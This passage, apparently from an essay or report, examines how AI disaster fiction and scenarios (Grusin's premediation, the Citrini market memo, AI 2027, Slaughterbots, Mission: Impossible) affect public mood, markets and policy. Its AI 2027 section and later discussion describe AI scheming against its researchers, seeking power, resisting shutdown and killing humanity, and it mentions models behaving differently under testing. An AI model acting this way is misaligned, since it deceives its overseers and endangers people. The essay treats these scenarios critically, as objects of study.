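Parikka describes *Premediation* as "primarily a book about America", and some readers may suspect that it generalises from one country's trauma. Mohr points out that in 2004 Grusin treated premediation as a fundamentally American response to 9/11, but by 2010 he thought it had begun earlier. The book's last chapter, *Conclusion* (2010), extends the theory to two hurricanes, the 2008 financial crisis and the protests in Iran, though still through their coverage in American media. Barreneche thinks the analysis reaches beyond America and applies it to Arab Spring reporting, which was full of speculation about how the revolts might unfold.

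The more broadly the theory applies, though, the less 9/11 explains. The televised atomic tests of the 1950s had already shown Americans a possible disaster in advance. At the same time, the strategist Herman Kahn was working through every nuclear war he could think of. According to Weber, he did this regardless of how probable each one was, which is very close to Grusin's definition of premediation. Parikka also doubts that premediation is new, and cites the historian Jonathan Crary's work on how early cinema trained people to wait for what came next. Grusin can reply that he claims only that premediation intensified after 9/11. That seems likely, but he would need to compare news coverage from before and after the attacks to show it.

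A more serious objection is that almost nothing could count against the theory. The Iraq war happened, and Grusin took this as a case of premediation making a war seem inevitable. Israel did not attack Iran in 2012, but he had already said that the warlike mood was real either way. Grusin (2014), in *Premediation and Social Justice (2)*, argues similarly about Ferguson, Missouri, where a grand jury was deciding whether to charge Darren Wilson, the police officer who had shot Michael Brown. Television channels illustrated reports of feared violence with pictures of violence from the previous summer. Grusin argued that this coverage would have encouraged racist attitudes even if the jury had charged Wilson and nobody had protested. He also believes that Occupy Wall Street gave the public the feeling of an occupation, although the protesters never occupied Wall Street.

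The best defence of Grusin's theory is that it describes the public mood before an event, so it should not be judged by the event itself. Researchers can measure that mood. They could show one group a report describing one way a war might start and another group a report describing ten, then ask both how avoidable the war seems. If the number of scenarios made no difference, that would count against Grusin's explanation of Iraq. In Ferguson, they could have compared the racial attitudes of people who had watched the coverage with those of similar people who had not. The theory is therefore at least partly testable, but Grusin mostly interprets coverage instead of testing its effects.

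Grusin has attempted one informal test. Stevenson (2008), in *Paranoia and Premediation*, describes a video in which Grusin imagined President Bush using a state of emergency to stay in office after January 2009, and wondered whether exposing the scenario might prevent it. Bush left on schedule, but he almost certainly would have done so without the video.

Barreneche complains that Grusin lists examples without analysing them individually when arguing that nothing can now happen outside its premediation. But Barreneche praises the book's case studies, above all the one about the photographs that American soldiers took of prisoners they were abusing at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Grusin suggests that these pictures caused more outrage than reports of torture at Guantánamo because the soldiers had shared them much as other people share holiday photos. This argument is specific and interesting, but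 it concerns how people reacted to photographs of past events, so it does little to support his claims about imagined futures.

### One machine revolt or many AI futures

By Grusin's standard, the old AI films were poor premediation as well as poor rehearsal. For most of the twentieth century, nearly all the famous stories about AI disasters had a machine turning on its makers. If Grusin is right, this repetition may have made a machine revolt less shocking if one ever happens. But it would do little to soften the shock of a different disaster, such as an epidemic that someone started with the help of an obedient AI system.

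People can now choose from many more futures. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence, *AI 2027* describes AI that speeds up its own development, and the Citrini memo describes a fictional economic crisis. This is probably enough variety for someone who follows the subject closely, but most people don't read long scenarios, and many of the Budapest students still drew on films for their bad futures.

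A large set of scenarios can also seem more varied than it is. Rewards influence which futures people describe, as they influence play in Grusin's video game. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes the bold predictions of AI researchers partly to vague basic theory and partly to the temptation to exploit the turmoil around AI. Someone who wants attention has a reason to prefer dramatic futures to dull ones. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives about AI risk may enter policy-making and leave less room for other approaches. A legislator who has read ten scenarios about a laboratory losing control of its system may have no picture of a benefits office whose staff have stopped checking the software's decisions.

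If Grusin's account of Iraq is correct, more variety would not solve everything. Scenarios with different outcomes for AI often share the assumption that companies will keep building more powerful systems. Someone who reads many of them might come to feel that this is inevitable, and warnings could produce that feeling as easily as advertisements could. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so they clearly haven't stopped objecting, but neither had the people who marched against the Iraq war in February 2003. To learn whether people feel that AI's development is inevitable, pollsters would have to ask separately whether they believe anyone can slow it down.

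Protection from shock could also have a drawback. The 9/11 Commission observed that a major effort is hardest to mount while a problem still seems minor, and becomes easier once everyone can see the danger, when it may be too late. A first serious AI accident that was still small enough to recover from might be governments' best opportunity to mount such an effort. If years of scenarios have made such an accident feel familiar to voters, they may demand less action after it than if it had shocked them.

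## Fictional accounts of AI disaster that affected markets and politics

If premediation works as Grusin says, an imagined future can have effects now, whether or not it happens. Share prices are useful evidence of such effects because they reflect what people do as well as how they feel. On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small American research firm published a fictional account of an economic collapse caused by AI. US shares fell the next day, and many journalists and analysts partly blamed the story.

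### The memo from June 2028

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which became known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is a fictional memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In it, unemployment has just reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is down 38 percent from its October 2026 peak. The memo explains how this happened, with invented headlines credited to real outlets such as Bloomberg and the Financial Times.

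The trouble starts with companies that rent software to other companies. AI has become so good at writing code that customers can threaten to build their own software, and one manager uses the threat to get a 30 percent discount. Software firms also charge for each employee who uses their product, so customers that lay off 15 percent of their staff pay 15 percent less. To survive, the software firms lay off their own staff and spend some of the savings on AI.

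Other firms do the same. One that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. It has quadrupled its AI budget while cutting its total costs by $15 million, which is why a weak economy doesn't slow the spread of AI in the story. People also let AI agents do their shopping. An agent compares every delivery service for each order, so DoorDash can no longer count on people opening its app out of habit.

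Most of the people who lose their jobs are well-paid office workers, and the memo says the best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of all consumer spending. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and newcomers like her push down the wages of existing drivers. As spending falls, firms that sell to consumers earn less, so they cut more staff and buy more AI, which the memo calls a loop "with no natural brake".

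Debt turns the slump into a financial crisis. Private lenders had financed buyouts of software companies, assuming customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. When the customers stop, the borrowers default. Some of the lenders had used money from life insurers they owned, so the losses reach ordinary people's savings, and markets crash in November 2027. By June 2028, people with excellent credit are starting to miss mortgage payments because they no longer earn what they did when they borrowed. The government relies on taxing wages, so it has less money just when more people need support.

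The memo is much closer to the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe than to the old fear of robots turning on their creators, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, links such essays to that fear. No machine in the story disobeys anyone. The memo also offers more practical ideas than most AI films do. Its politicians debate a tax on the computing that AI uses, which would help pay for support for displaced workers, and a scheme to give the public a share of the returns from AI. The preface expresses the hope that readers will be "more prepared" for unlikely but very bad outcomes.

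### What moved share prices

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1.04 percent. Edwards (2026), in *With his tariff plan in tatters*, traced the panic to two sources, "one real and one fictitious": a fight over tariffs and the memo. The previous Friday, the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's sweeping import taxes, and he had responded by announcing new ones. PBS's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026), an Associated Press market report, likewise begins with the tariffs before turning to investors' fears about which companies AI would hurt.

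Software shares fell by 3.82 percent, much more than the market as a whole. Tariffs on imported goods don't easily explain that, but the memo wasn't the only news about AI. Edwards mentions IBM's 13 percent fall, its worst day since 2000, in connection with the memo, but the memo doesn't name IBM. Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* cites a CNBC report that IBM fell after the AI company Anthropic described new abilities of its programming tool, Claude Code. Software shares had also been falling for weeks before the memo appeared.

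The best evidence for the memo's influence is that shares in companies it named, including DoorDash, American Express and ServiceNow, fell after it came out. Fahrutdinov, in *Alchemist" who earned 200%*, relays an interview in which Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, told Bloomberg that the reaction surprised him and that investors had already been worried. He said his firm had not bet against any of those three companies. To estimate the memo's effect, researchers could compare hourly share prices of the companies it named with those of similar companies it left out. The memo probably moved some shares, but without such a comparison nobody can say how much of the fall in the whole market it caused. That fall was modest, and the day after it the S&P 500 was less than 2 percent below its level a month earlier.

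An investor who sold shares in a vulnerable company may have protected herself, but the buyer took on the risk. According to Fahrutdinov, Van Geelen's own model portfolio was not set up for a crisis and still held AI companies such as Nvidia. Laid-off workers and mortgage borrowers, who suffer most in the story, gained nothing from the trades.

People with the power to help workers who lose their jobs did at least discuss the memo. CPA Practice Advisor's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026) reports that Christopher Waller, a governor of the US central bank, said the memo overstated the effect on jobs. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) observes that a debate among technologists and economists was getting wider attention, and that people were discussing the dangers as near-term risks. This attention could lead to preparation,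 but it is far from a programme for those workers.

The basic idea was not new. A few days earlier, another governor, Michael Barr, had described a possible future in which much of the population is "essentially unemployable". According to Fortune's *AI doomsday where many workers are essentially unemployable is totally possible* (2026), Barr presented this as one of three scenarios and thought the data so far fitted gradual adoption better. The memo added named companies, a chain of events and a date. These details may have alarmed investors more because they could look up the companies and sell their shares.

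Calling the memo fiction did little to reduce its influence. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market dip might be the first caused partly by "a self-published work of fiction". The economics blogger Noah Smith dismissed the memo as a "scary bedtime story", according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). But a trader who agreed with Smith still had a reason to sell if she expected the memo to scare other people, so a story can move a market even if hardly anyone believes it.

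### Checking the plot

Unlike most disaster stories, the memo drew expert criticism within days. Frank Flight, a strategist at the large trading firm Citadel Securities, raised several objections in the firm's *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026).

The first concerns speed. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users find less benefit in them. Flight argued that AI might improve itself rapidly without companies adopting it as quickly. Surveys showed that the share of people using AI at work every day was fairly stable, and job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year before. These figures are evidence that a collapse had not already begun. They are weaker evidence about 2027, and the memo ends by returning to February 2026, when its loops "have not begun".

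Flight also pointed out that replacing office workers would take enormous amounts of computing. If demand pushed up the price of computing until a machine cost more than a person for some tasks, firms would keep the person. This would be the brake the memo says is missing, although its strength depends on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run.

Flight's most technical objection comes from national accounting, where everything an economy produces must also be counted as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. The memo describes "Ghost GDP", output that "never circulates through the real economy". Flight replied that total demand can't collapse while measured output is soaring. This is a good reason to reject "Ghost GDP" as a literal description. But the memo's economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and output and spending can fall together without breaking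 any accounting rule. Whether governments would let that happen is a harder question, and Flight expected democracies to step in with regulation and public money.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman doubted that there would be a recession. He argued that AI would make many things cheaper, so people who kept their incomes could buy more. He could see AI causing a recession only if the people who lost out were deep in debt, and he saw no evidence that they were. He doesn't discuss the memo's long account of software loans and mortgages, which describes that kind of debt, though the defaults in it are invented and so aren't evidence.

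Other experts were less sure, at least about share prices. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a poll of finance specialists on whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the value of firms with many office workers. Weighted by confidence, 61 percent were uncertain, 29 percent disagreed and 10 percent agreed. One respondent, Anil Kashyap, thought the memo had large organisations changing far faster than was plausible. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) mentions a precedent that partly supports the memo. During what economists call Engels' pause, in late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century Britain, output per person rose while wages stagnated. This makes a long period of stagnant wages more believable, but not a crash within two years.

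The memo probably drew serious responses because its form was ambiguous. Investors read it as a scenario, so economists thought it worth correcting. Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, which it would be unlikely to do for a novel.

### The Martian panic of 1938

Krugman compared the memo to Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast on 30 October 1938, which presented a Martian invasion as a series of news bulletins. He wrote that thousands of Americans panicked and some fled their homes, and suggested that the Depression and the approach of war had made people easy to frighten. Investors in February 2026 were similarly anxious about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran.

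Historians have since found that the panic was much smaller than the legend suggests. In a 2013 article for Slate, Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow pointed to a ratings survey that telephoned 5,000 households that night. Only about 2 percent were listening to Welles, and none of them told the interviewer that they were hearing a news broadcast. Pooley and Socolow argued that newspapers, which had been losing advertising to radio, exaggerated the scare to show that radio was irresponsible. The psychologist Hadley Cantril then gave the story academic credibility in a 1940 book, which estimated that more than a million people had been frightened or disturbed. That estimate is weak evidence of panic because it includes people who were only disturbed, and because the poll behind it took place weeks later, when people had already read about the supposed hysteria.

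A. Brad Schwartz reached a more mixed conclusion in *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), after reading some 2,000 letters that listeners sent to Welles and to the government. Some listeners were terrified, and a few fled their homes, but he found no mass panic. Frightened listeners were more likely than bored ones to write, so even these letters probably overstate the fear.

The comparison therefore supports a different lesson from Krugman's, which is that people can overstate a story's effects. In 1938 journalists turned scattered incidents into a story about the power of radio, and in 2026 people may have credited the memo with falls in share prices that had several causes. Edwards quotes a Financial Times comment that we are now at a point where blog posts move shares, "or at least where people think that they do". The evidence from 2026 is better in one respect, since the exchanges recorded every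 sale, but they did not record why anyone sold.

The audiences also made different mistakes, if they made any. The frightened listeners in 1938 mistook fiction for a real event, and would have stopped worrying as soon as they learned that Welles's programme was a play. Readers of the memo could see that it was set in 2028, so they had to decide how likely its scenario was.

### *AI 2027* and its readers in government

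*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of an AI takeover, appeared in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he doubted the company would act responsibly, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month, with charts and long supplements explaining the forecasts. The team drew on expert comments and about 25 tabletop exercises, and Alexander rewrote the material to make it more engaging.

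OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, so each system helps build a better one. China steals one of the models, which gives both countries a reason to hurry. In 2027 researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is working against them and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. A small committee must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other the committee shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems that are easier to understand. Humanity survives, but a handful of people hold enormous power.

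This comes closer to a rehearsal than most disaster stories do, because it shows a decision, the evidence available at the time and the results of choosing differently. But readers can't try a third option, and few of them will ever sit on such a committee.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the scenario "AI 2027". When Douthat asked whether the government might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, and wondered what would happen if America paused and China did not. The same worry drives the characters in the scenario's disastrous ending. Vance could have picked up that worry in many other places, and nothing he said shows that the scenario changed a policy. As with Richard Clarke and Tom Clancy's novels, an official in a position to act had read the story, but it offered him no solution to the dilemma it described.

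Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected that the story was fiction rather than science, and that vivid tales of imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money. In June 2025, a blogger called titotal examined the computer model behind the story's dates. One version assumed that the length of task AI could handle would grow ever faster, so that it reached infinity within a few years. This is a serious fault, because the model would have predicted nearly the same rapid progress from much weaker systems. The team behind the model acknowledged several of the problems and revised its work.

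Its forecasts have since moved later and then earlier. In April 2025 the writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for the key breakthroughs, though most of them thought a later date was more likely than not. In December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. In November 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its contributors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

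These revisions are a strength of the project, since forecasters should learn from events. But the story has stayed the same, so someone who read it in 2025 may remember the date in the title and never hear about the later estimates. That is a problem if she is using the forecast to make plans. The label mattered mainly because the work was both a forecast and a story, so supporters could cite the research while sceptics could dismiss it all as science fiction.

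### *Slaughterbots* at the United Nations

To campaign against autonomous weapons, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from advanced technology. Campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva during United Nations talks on these weapons. In the film, an executive presents a palm-sized drone that can recognise a person's face and fire an explosive charge into their skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and student activists. At the end, Russell appears as himself, says the film is "more than just speculation", and asks viewers to help stop such weapons.

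The film is about deliberate misuse, which the famous AI films mostly ignore. It also calls for a ban, and the Geneva audience included people who could negotiate one.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, replied in IEEE Spectrum that the film was misleading. He argued that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones for indiscriminate killing, that defenders could stop small ones with something as simple as netting, and that a treaty would not bind terrorists. Russell and several colleagues answered that terrorists could not get the drones unless arms manufacturers produced them in large numbers, so a treaty could still cut off the supply. They seem to be right about that, but Scharre's remark about netting points to a gap in the film. Its victims have almost no defence that works, so viewers see why they should want a ban but learn very little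 about how to protect a building.

Governments did little to restrict the weapons in the years that followed. In 2019 the countries in the Geneva talks endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons. The film deserves little credit for these steps, since diplomats had been discussing the subject in Geneva since 2014. By the end of 2025 there was still no treaty banning the weapons, but that doesn't prove the film failed to persuade people, because the talks work by consensus and a few military powers can block an agreement that most countries want.

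### President Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film's opening minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills the crew. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

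Reed's remark supports a weaker claim than the common retelling, in which the film produced the policy. He allowed that Biden was already worried, and said the president had also seen fake AI images of himself and learned how AI can clone a voice. The White House had begun working on AI policy before the film came out. It published a set of AI principles in October 2022 and called in the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, it announced that it was already developing an executive order. The film may have made Biden more determined or impatient, but there is no sign that it gave him the idea for the order.

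The order has little in common with the plot. It required companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests, and it also dealt with privacy, discrimination, jobs and the misuse of biology. Officials and outside experts had been working on these subjects for years. Biden knew he was watching a thriller, but he could have found the Entity ridiculous and still come away uneasy about real systems.

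Of these cases, the order has the clearest link to new safeguards. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to develop tests for advanced models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but his administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

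## Sociotechnical imaginaries of AI

An idea about the future tends to last longer once it has an office, staff and a budget, as the survival of the American AI Safety Institute suggests. Scholars of science and politics call a vision of the future with this kind of backing a "sociotechnical imaginary". Unlike premediation, which needs only a supply of imagined futures, an imaginary also needs people working to bring one about. The concept is therefore relevant to the fourth premise of the rehearsal argument, which requires stories to reach people who can act.

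### From nuclear power to company essays

The term "sociotechnical imaginaries" comes from Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and society, and Sang-Hyun Kim. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a "potentially runaway technology" that needed containing. South Korea's vision was "atoms for development", in which nuclear power would help build the nation. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions led the two countries to respond very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

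As defined in 2009, a sociotechnical imaginary belonged to a nation and was expressed in its scientific and technological projects. By 2015, when Jasanoff and Kim published the essay collection *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, the definition had widened to include the imaginaries of companies, social movements and professional societies. *Shaping the future* (2025), a review by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne of 306 articles that use the concept, quotes the new definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Under this definition, the people who hold such a vision share an idea of how society should work, and they believe that science and technology can bring that society about and that it will support further advances.

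"Collectively held" excludes individuals' private visions. According to *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, a page by Jasanoff's research group, the Harvard STS Program, one person's vision becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it and start trying to make it real. The definition sets no minimum number of people. Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, asks what makes the adoption of a vision communal. The group could range from the staff of one company to most of a country.

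"Institutionally stabilised" means that organisations have built the vision into their laws, budgets or routines. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against opening a completed nuclear power station, and their parliament then banned nuclear power. The ban still applies, even to Austrians who have never thought about nuclear power.

A vision is "publicly performed" when people act it out in front of others. The Harvard STS Program gives the example of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, which offered a hopeful picture of nuclear energy to set against Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) treats essays by the heads of AI companies as performances too. The paper argues that when Sam Altman of OpenAI writes that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now", he presents his company as acting for humanity and not just for itself.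 Performance in Anderson's sense is different because it involves practising a response, which publishing an essay does not.

### Undesirable futures

The word "desirable" seems to exclude disaster fiction, since hardly anyone wants the futures such fiction depicts. Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, a chapter of a master's thesis, explains why Jasanoff included the word. She thinks people develop new technologies because they hope for social progress, and that their fears accompany this hope.

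On this view, an imaginary can include a disaster that the desired future must avoid. The American vision of nuclear power included one, because a government can present itself as a responsible regulator only if people believe there is something to contain. Austria went further and made the absence of a technology part of the future it wanted. For AI, the desired future might be one in which people benefit from powerful systems and keep control of them, with *The Terminator* as the picture of failure.

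Jasanoff's group also includes dystopias more directly. The Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers* observes that some artistic visions have been powerful enough to enter widely shared imaginaries. Its main example is *Frankenstein*, which has come to stand for technology out of control and still inspires names for new fears, such as "Frankenfoods" for genetically modified food. It adds that films such as *Godzilla* helped define postwar imaginaries of nuclear and biological catastrophe. Nobody desired those catastrophes, so the group is using the term more loosely than its own definition allows. The strict sense is more useful for judging preparedness because it distinguishes a widely recognised fear from a programme that someone is carrying out.

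A story can spread widely while losing most of its content, and "Frankenfoods" is a good example. Shelley's Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature as soon as it comes to life, and much of the harm follows from that neglect. A shopper who uses the word probably means only that scientists have made something unnatural. She has picked up an attitude, in Burke's sense, but not the lesson that makers should look after what they make, which is arguably more useful for an AI company.

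The theory explains little about how fiction enters an imaginary. In a 2017 review, Matthew Paskins complains that *Dreamscapes of Modernity* is "strikingly uninterested" in the ways culture passes visions on. A chapter on Rwanda mentions that schoolchildren celebrated the opening of a computer centre with a comic sketch about how computers would transform their lives. Paskins points out that the chapter doesn't discuss the sketch's content.

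### How a story could become policy

Jasanoff describes four phases in the life of an imaginary. It originates with a few people, becomes embedded in institutions and everyday things, meets resistance, and extends to new places. To go through these phases, a disaster story would have to circulate, a group would have to adopt it as a guide to action, and institutions would have to spend money or make laws because of it.

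Stories about machine revolts have circulated, but an imaginary in Jasanoff's sense needs institutional support. Vicsek and Pinter distinguish such an imaginary from what their Budapest students could imagine.

Scholars call a vision a "vanguard vision" when a small group promotes it before it has wide support. Groups that warn about AI fit this description fairly well. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Center for AI Safety then gathered signatures for a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

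Institutions responded to these warnings. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. In California, the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute is a clearer case of stabilisation, since it is a permanent state body that studies loss of control along with more immediate dangers.

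A vision can also fail to become an imaginary. Hendriks and colleagues describe research on Sweden, where technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air gained support among technical experts and some policymakers but never among the wider public. They conclude that the path from vision to imaginary is neither automatic nor linear.

For AI, the link between the stories and the groups is the weakest. Von der Leyen was repeating a statement by experts, not the plot of a film. Grba plausibly argues that Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and others inspired several generations of scientists and engineers, but that doesn't show that these writers led anyone to sign the statement. They may have inspired more people to build AI than to restrain it. To credit fiction, a historian would need evidence like Richard Clarke's testimony about Tom Clancy's novels.

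Stories of AI disaster also compete with more attractive visions. *The Stories We Govern By* cites a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, and as a reason for the state to take the lead. Governments can find such promises hard to abandon, because investments require returns and people expect politicians to deliver. A minister who has promised national success through AI has a reason to treat stories about its dangers as a nuisance.

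### Three manifestos

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three rival visions of AI by closely reading one text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares runs, represents people who fear extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" represents accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics who focus on present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. Oldenburg and Papyshev ask what future each text promotes, whom it favours, how it portrays science and how much people can still change.

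| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future it wants | Humanity survives | Growth and abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| Who should steer | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs and markets | The communities affected |
| What happens otherwise | Superintelligent AI wipes people out | Society stagnates | Existing inequalities get worse |
| Main remedy | An international "off switch" for AI development | Fewer restrictions | Shared research, and the right to refuse a technology |

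Their main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, meaning they present the future as fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy. This stretches the word. A doctor who tells a patient that he will die without an operation isn't a fatalist, because she is recommending the operation. By this standard, almost any warning or campaign would count as deterministic. The stronger criticism is that each text presents only one remedy, so a reader of MIRI's text may never consider a modest measure such as a better system for reporting accidents.

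The three texts show that these visions exist, that their supporters state them publicly, and that those supporters disagree about who should have power. The texts can't show how many people hold each view, or whether the texts themselves are typical. Many researchers who take extinction seriously, for example, don't share MIRI's near-certainty. Nor can the texts show whether these visions influenced governments. Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in several policies, including Biden's executive order, which singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They interpret this threshold as reflecting a belief that more computing means more danger. But officials might have chosen it because a company can estimate its computing before training a model, when nobody can yet test what the model does. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas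 reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out.

They would prefer governments to learn from observed harms, run small trials and revise their rules. One objection is that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no second chance. They reply that governments can treat frightening scenarios as hypotheses to test, and that nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island. They concede that it is still disputed whether AI will produce survivable accidents of that kind.

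### Eighty-one papers on existential risk

Bareis and colleagues examined a much larger set of texts. In September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals for work on AI and existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or future, and got 233 results. Removing duplicates and papers that were not mainly about the subject left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

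Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers described dangerous AI as conscious, sentient or autonomous, often without explaining how a machine would become so. Estimates of dates and probabilities were very common, and Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesses seem precise. One paper, for instance, argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on. The review concludes that these futures are mostly "wishful worries", David Brock's phrase for "problems that it would be nice to have", as opposed to the real troubles of the present.

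Much of this is fair criticism of those papers, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk. Much technical research on AI safety appears in conference papers, preprints and company reports. The search also depended on phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", and a laboratory study of models that behave differently when tested might use none of them. Bareis and colleagues accept that the databases leave out some scientific views, though they are referring to the views of critics of the risk. Their search also came before the evidence in the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. Wiener's worry about a machine that carries out its instructions too literally does not require the machine to be conscious.

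The review also overstates how much influence the idea of existential risk has had in Washington. It says that Andreessen's ties to Vice President Vance helped bring the idea to the centre of American policymaking. But Andreessen's manifesto attacks it as an enemy of progress, so his influence probably worked against it.

### Judging the argument and not its source

Some critics object to where the worry about existential risk from AI comes from or whom it helps. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls claims about this risk "sociotechnical fictions" that draw attention away from current problems and justify giving a few people control over AI. Grba connects such claims with science fiction, religious longing and the technology industry's interests.

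These accounts may be right about the politics, but an idea can have a strange origin and still be true. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves. Similarly, a safety researcher who got her first idea from *2001* still has to give reasons why a real system might resist shutdown, and critics have to answer them.

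Grba does this in places. He criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that a program built to pursue one goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. This is a real argument, but it misses Bostrom's main point that a system might seek power as a means, because money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. A better reply would show that systems won't pursue such means, or that people could stop them if they did. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper is among the 81, argues that slowing hardware progress and falling research productivity will limit how fast AI can improve itself. That claim can be tested against events. The AI Futures Project's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company counts against it, although it doesn't remove the physical limits.

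Bareis and colleagues similarly say that a speculative future is only as convincing as its premises. They also recommend asking who is speaking and what that person stands to gain, which is sensible if the answer leads people to check a claim more carefully rather than simply reject it. A claim's cultural source also matters. If millions of people expect a machine revolt because they have seen one at the cinema, their number adds almost nothing to the evidence for it.

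### Reaching people who can act

A story can reach a powerful person directly, as *AI 2027* reached Vance, but that person then needs to know what to do about it. An organisation can help by turning a general fear, such as the fear of Skynet, into a specific request that an institution can grant, such as funding a testing institute or requiring companies to report large training runs. The fourth premise is therefore most likely to hold if an organisation already has a proposal when officials become worried.

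Very little of the original story remains after this process. An official could apply a threshold of 10^26 operations without having seen *The Terminator*, so such measures are poor evidence that anyone learned from a story how to respond.

Many of the people who must act on AI risk work for companies, which have their own imaginaries. An engineer who took a useful warning from *2001* may work for an employer whose plans depend on releasing the next model quickly. She can rewrite a shutdown procedure if that is part of her job, but she can't delay the release unless the company has given someone the authority to delay it.

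Institutions can also adopt the wrong lesson, and once it is written into law they may need years to correct it, far longer than a viewer might need to unlearn something false from a film. Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise the European Union's AI Act for sorting uses of AI into levels of risk in advance, because a "low-risk" system might do harm in a setting nobody foresaw. The Act allows the European Commission to add to its list of high-risk uses, but someone must first notice the harm and make the case for the change.

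## Stories told to prevent what they depict

Austria's ban on nuclear power is meant to prevent a reactor accident in the country, and does nothing to prepare Austrians for one. Some disaster fiction is also meant to prevent what it depicts. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), a nuclear war has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere, and people in Australia are waiting for the fallout. They all die, whatever they do. Readers couldn't learn from the book how to survive such a war, so if it did any good, it was by making them more determined to avoid one.

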